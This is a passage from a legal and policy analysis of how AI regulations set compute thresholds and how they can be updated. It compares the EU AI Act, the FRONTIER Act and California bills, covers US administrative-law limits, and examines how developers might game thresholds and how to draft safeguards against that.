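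| Time to issue the rule | Growth of the largest run | Old line as a share of the largest run | Compute then needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1-fold | 1/21 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 years | 9.9-fold | 1/99 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.5 years | 209-fold | about 1/2,100 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 4 years | 448-fold | about 1/4,500 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

The lower rows are illustrations, since nobody knows whether either rate will last four years. Actual growth also comes in jumps like Grok-3's, so an agency could fall behind by much more or much less than the table shows.

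A small change to a number may take less time than a new rule, and an agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier also cite an agency that relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. A regulator that recalculates a compute line every quarter could make a similar argument, but a company could challenge it in court each time. Congress can avoid that by writing a faster procedure into the statute, such as letting the agency issue a rule immediately and take comments afterwards.

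### Who holds the power now

The laws and bills with a fixed compute threshold differ a good deal in how they let it change.

| Law or bill | Who changes the threshold | Direction | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | Delegated act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Notice and comment, then 180 days' notice |
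| California's SB 53 | Legislature | Up or down | New law, after yearly recommendations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary and Congress | Up or down | Proposal, then joint resolution |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Up or down | State regulation |

The Commission can amend details of an EU law through a measure called a delegated act. Bullock and colleagues note that the AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The largest training run would grow between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold during those three to six months, in addition to any growth while the Commission was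 drafting. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but the figure that negotiators agreed in December 2023 still stands.

California's legislators considered letting the state's Attorney General move the line. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes that answered the bill's opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. If a bill adopting the first recommendations followed SB 53's timetable, with a signature in September and a start in January, the new line would apply from January 2028. The largest training run would have grown 4.6-fold over the preceding year.

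The 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is less flexible than it looks. According to Biometric Update, Congress would have to approve any new definition by joint resolution, which, like an ordinary law, needs a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

SB 1047 required the agency to set new compute thresholds from 2027. If the agency missed the deadline, the old thresholds would stay in force, which was a sensible default. However, the bill also covered a model only if it cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that figure. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of computation halved every two years, the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to 4 × 10^26 operations by 2028 without anyone deciding to raise it.

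An earlier version of SB 1047 contained a formula that effectively lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, about 2.8 × 10^24 operations would have been enough by 2026. Unlike a compute band, this formula holds the level of ability constant, and no leading developer can move it by training a larger model. However, it is hard to decide what a developer could reasonably have expected before training.

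The power to change the number may not be enough. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues describe several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". Training compute could also become obsolete as a measure if models gain more of their ability after pretraining, and an official who may change only the number of operations could then do little about it.

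### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending tests. The official must review them at least every two years, and should set each new figure to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

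Those instructions conflict. Suppose testers find in 2027 that a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Two years later, a developer could produce the same ability with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. To account for algorithmic efficiency, the official would have to lower the threshold to cover that developer, but the official can only raise it or leave it alone. The clause that grants the power refers only to increases, and the review covers only whether "an increase is warranted", so a lawyer would have a weak case for arguing that the duty to choose the best figure implies a power to lower it.

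Mistakes would also be hard to correct. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 and a dangerous model then appeared at 3 × 10^26, the official could perhaps repeal the increase, since agencies can generally repeal their own rules. But lowering the threshold below 10^26 would require a new law.

There are legitimate reasons to let officials raise thresholds but not lower them. Dollar amounts, which the clause also covers, need to rise with inflation. Small developers also know that no official can suddenly extend the law to them, which probably makes the bill easier to pass. A drafter could keep the one-way rule for the dollar tests and let officials move the compute threshold in either direction.

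Even increases in the threshold would be slow. Six months of rulemaking and 180 days' notice add up to about a year, or 4.6-fold growth. If rulemaking took as long as the Department of Transportation's average, the total would be two years, or about 21-fold growth. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the bill sets 180-day deadlines for three other rulemakings, which matches the fastest agency estimate. Changes to the threshold have no such deadline. A and B, which would like C and D to stay covered, would have good reason to send the agency long comments that it must answer.

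Trahan's revised bill may handle this differently. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues compare the three federal bills but do not discuss how any of them would update its thresholds. Anyone borrowing the July clause should check it against the revised text first.

### What American law requires

Congress often puts a general definition in a statute and leaves the details to an agency. The safest way is to state the agency's power explicitly. The federal pesticide law, for example, defines a pest to include any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

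Congress now takes a greater risk when it doesn't say who may define a statute's terms. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of between a quarter and three horsepower, although Congress had not expressly asked it to define the term. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and a judge would now decide which side had read the statute better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who may define them, C could raise the same objection against an agency that chose a band of one order of magnitude.

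The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Under it, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down an EPA rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Bullock and colleagues imagine an agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI needs little compute to reach the frontier. If the agency switched to a capability test, a court might find that Congress had never clearly authorised the expansion. A statute should therefore explicitly authorise the regulator to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

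When Congress delegates power to a regulator, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide how that power is used. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently, striking down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. Bullock and colleagues warned in 2024 that the Court might become stricter, but in 2025 it kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A clause that requires the regulator to cover models with certain dangerous abilities, and sets a range for the width of the band, should easily pass.

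Companies are also entitled to fair notice of what the law requires before the government punishes them. A formula that nobody outside the regulator can calculate would not give C that notice, but publishing the line largely solves the problem. A line based on the largest run to date normally only rises, so a change frees developers and covers nobody new. The line can fall, however, when a reported figure is corrected. Suppose A reports 2 × 10^27, a developer relies on the resulting line of 2 × 10^26, and an audit later finds that A's true figure was 1.2 × 10^27. The line falls to 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer's model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26, is now covered. The developer should get time to comply and no penalty for the period before the correction.

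### Whether a private company's run can set the line

A federal agency may adopt an outside technical standard in a regulation, but it must specify which version. If the organisation behind the standard revises it, the regulation does not change until the agency amends it. Congress has more freedom. It defined "drug" partly by reference to current and future editions of the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a privately published compendium. It also told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt later revisions of a private body's toy-safety standard.

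A regulation that set the line at a tenth of the largest run would probably not break this rule on versions, because the formula is complete as written and the size of the run is a fact to feed into it, like a price or an inflation figure. But the reasons behind the rule still partly apply. Unlike the *Pharmacopeia*, which anyone can read, A's training compute is secret, and A competes with the companies whose duties depend on that figure.

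The Supreme Court objected to that kind of conflict in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court complained that their interests might be "adverse to the interests of others in the same business". A's lawyers could distinguish the case because A only trains a model and has no legal authority over C. But a rule that turned A's reports directly into C's duties would be uncomfortably close to the law the Court struck down.

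*Consumers' Research* suggests a way round this. The case concerned charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. Every quarter a private non-profit company projects the cost and adds up the revenue that carriers report, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the percentage of that revenue they must pay. The Court accepted the arrangement because the decision remained with the Commission. An AI regulator could likewise verify the reference figure, adopt it formally and publish the line in its own name. Putting the formula in the statute would strengthen the arrangement further. The federal limits on regulations do not bind California, which has its own administrative law.

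### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies, which would avoid most of these problems. Its sample clause covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier.

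Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because some of AI's risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, for example, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's ordinary loans can become risky overnight if the bank manages itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole institution.

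A company-wide rule also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer can report at regular intervals on new abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between.

Suppose A spends $20 billion a year, B $8 billion, C $2 billion, D $1.2 billion and E $300 million. The test covers A, B, C and D both before and after A's new run. A cannot affect C's status by lying about the run, splitting it or finishing it three days late, which is a strong argument for the proposal.

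However, developers could game a spending test in other ways. D could split its research between two affiliates that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as in banking and labour law, and that evasion by so few firms would be obvious. Their argument is persuasive where the statute defines affiliates properly, but the July FRONTIER Act does not.

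Accounting choices would be harder to see. If D's parent company owned the data centres, the parent could charge D $300 million for computing that would cost $550 million elsewhere. D's reported spending would fall to $950 million, below the line, with no change in its research. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing computing at average market prices. D could also book part of its research as the cost of serving customers, so the law would need a definition of research spending that an accountant can audit. Moving an expense from December to January would achieve little under the FRONTIER Act's rolling 36-month test.

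Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending line to need changing much less often than a model-based one. That is probably true if the line only has to identify the leading companies, but the same money buys more ability each year. If the price of computation halves every two years and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same compute budget can do about 8.5 times as much after one year. If E then spent all of its $300 million on compute, it would get what costs about $2.5 billion today, which is more than C's whole budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to firms behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that.

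They also discuss a mixed design, in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law. If a compute band triggered this coverage, little except the penalty would discourage A from understating its training compute, as with the company-wide duties in the earlier misreporting example. The spending test is better for duties that belong to the company, such as security and internal governance. A compute line can then determine which models need examination before release, including a cheap but powerful one.

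### Keeping a model covered

If coverage ends whenever the line rises past a model, C has a reason to drag out its safety tests until A finishes its next run. The law can remove that reason by keeping a model covered once it enters the band. But permanent coverage would leave the regulator overseeing a growing number of old models, and it would make the moment of entry far more valuable to A.

In the earlier example, C's compliance was worth $12 million a year to A and each day of delay cost A $1 million, so one more quarter of coverage justified waiting three days. If the model stays covered for five years, A gains $60 million and could profitably wait up to 60 days. If C can remove it from coverage after a six-month evaluation, A gains $6 million and would wait at most six days.

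Models under continued coverage therefore need a way to leave it, such as passing the evaluation proposed earlier, and the regulator could keep a list of those that have passed. Bullock and colleagues point to a similar list under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA lists chemicals already made in the country and applies extra scrutiny to any others.

This also gives developers more reason to learn what their own models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies will avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers regulation. Here C is already covered, so it gains by testing early. The regulator should be able to take a model off the list if someone later finds an ability that the first tests missed. A deadline for completing evaluations would stop an understaffed regulator from keeping C covered by default. A developer that deletes every copy of a model should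 be free of its security duties immediately.

### A drafting sequence

The order of the provisions matters because each relies on the ones before it. For example, a drafter has to define training compute before choosing a reference run, and choose the run before deciding when to record it.

| Provision | Manipulation it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count all training behind a model's weights | Splitting a run into stages | Records of every earlier version, and disputes over synthetic data |
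| Measure from the second-largest developer | The leader misstating or resizing its run | A wider band when the leader pulls ahead, and more influence for B |
| Average the reference over a year, or choose the snapshot date secretly | Timing a run around a known date | A line that lags with averaging, or is harder to predict with a secret date |
| Add a floor | Exaggerating a run to exempt smaller models | More covered models each year, and a number that someone must keep lowering |
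| Keep models covered until they pass an evaluation | Stalling tests until the line rises | A backlog, and a larger prize for whoever controls entry |
| Disregard arrangements made mainly to change coverage | Schemes that the counting rule did not foresee | Slow cases that turn on proof of motive |
| Audit the figures and fine false reports in proportion to turnover | Lying | Access to trade secrets, and competition for scarce auditors |

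The audit should cover at least the three largest developers, because a newcomer or a false report can change which developer is second. The July FRONTIER Act lacks the employee protection suggested earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the act for accepting incident reports from anyone without protecting the employees who send them.

The last step is the power to make changes, and a drafter could write it along these lines:

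> The regulator shall verify the reference figure and publish the line each quarter. It may raise or lower the floor by rule, and may replace training compute with a better measure of dangerous capability. A rule that lowers the floor may take effect before public comment, but lapses after one year unless the regulator considers the comments and confirms it.

The faster route is for lowering the threshold because a mistaken exemption can do more harm than a few months of unnecessary paperwork. But an official could use this route against a company the government dislikes, so the clause should apply to every developer above the new threshold and exempt training runs already under way.

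Few laws need all of these safeguards. For a transparency law, honest counting, a floor and a serious fine may be enough. The others are worth adding mainly in a licensing law, where A would gain much more if the law covered C.

Suppose a licensing law adopts the whole sequence, with a floor of 5 × 10^25 for security and reporting duties and a band of k = 0.5 for full examination. A's older model and B's are both more than a year old, so averaging leaves the reference at B's 3 × 10^26. The line for full examination is then 9.5 × 10^25. A and B are above it, C and D have only the security and reporting duties, and E has none. If A now reports 8 × 10^26 instead of 1.2 × 10^27, the line and each developer's duties stay the same.

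B, however, could bring C's model under full examination by understating its own run by a little over 5%, because C's model, at 9 × 10^25, is only just below the line. An audit might miss this, since the best method proposed so far could be off by 6%. In such close cases, C would need the right of rebuttal suggested earlier.
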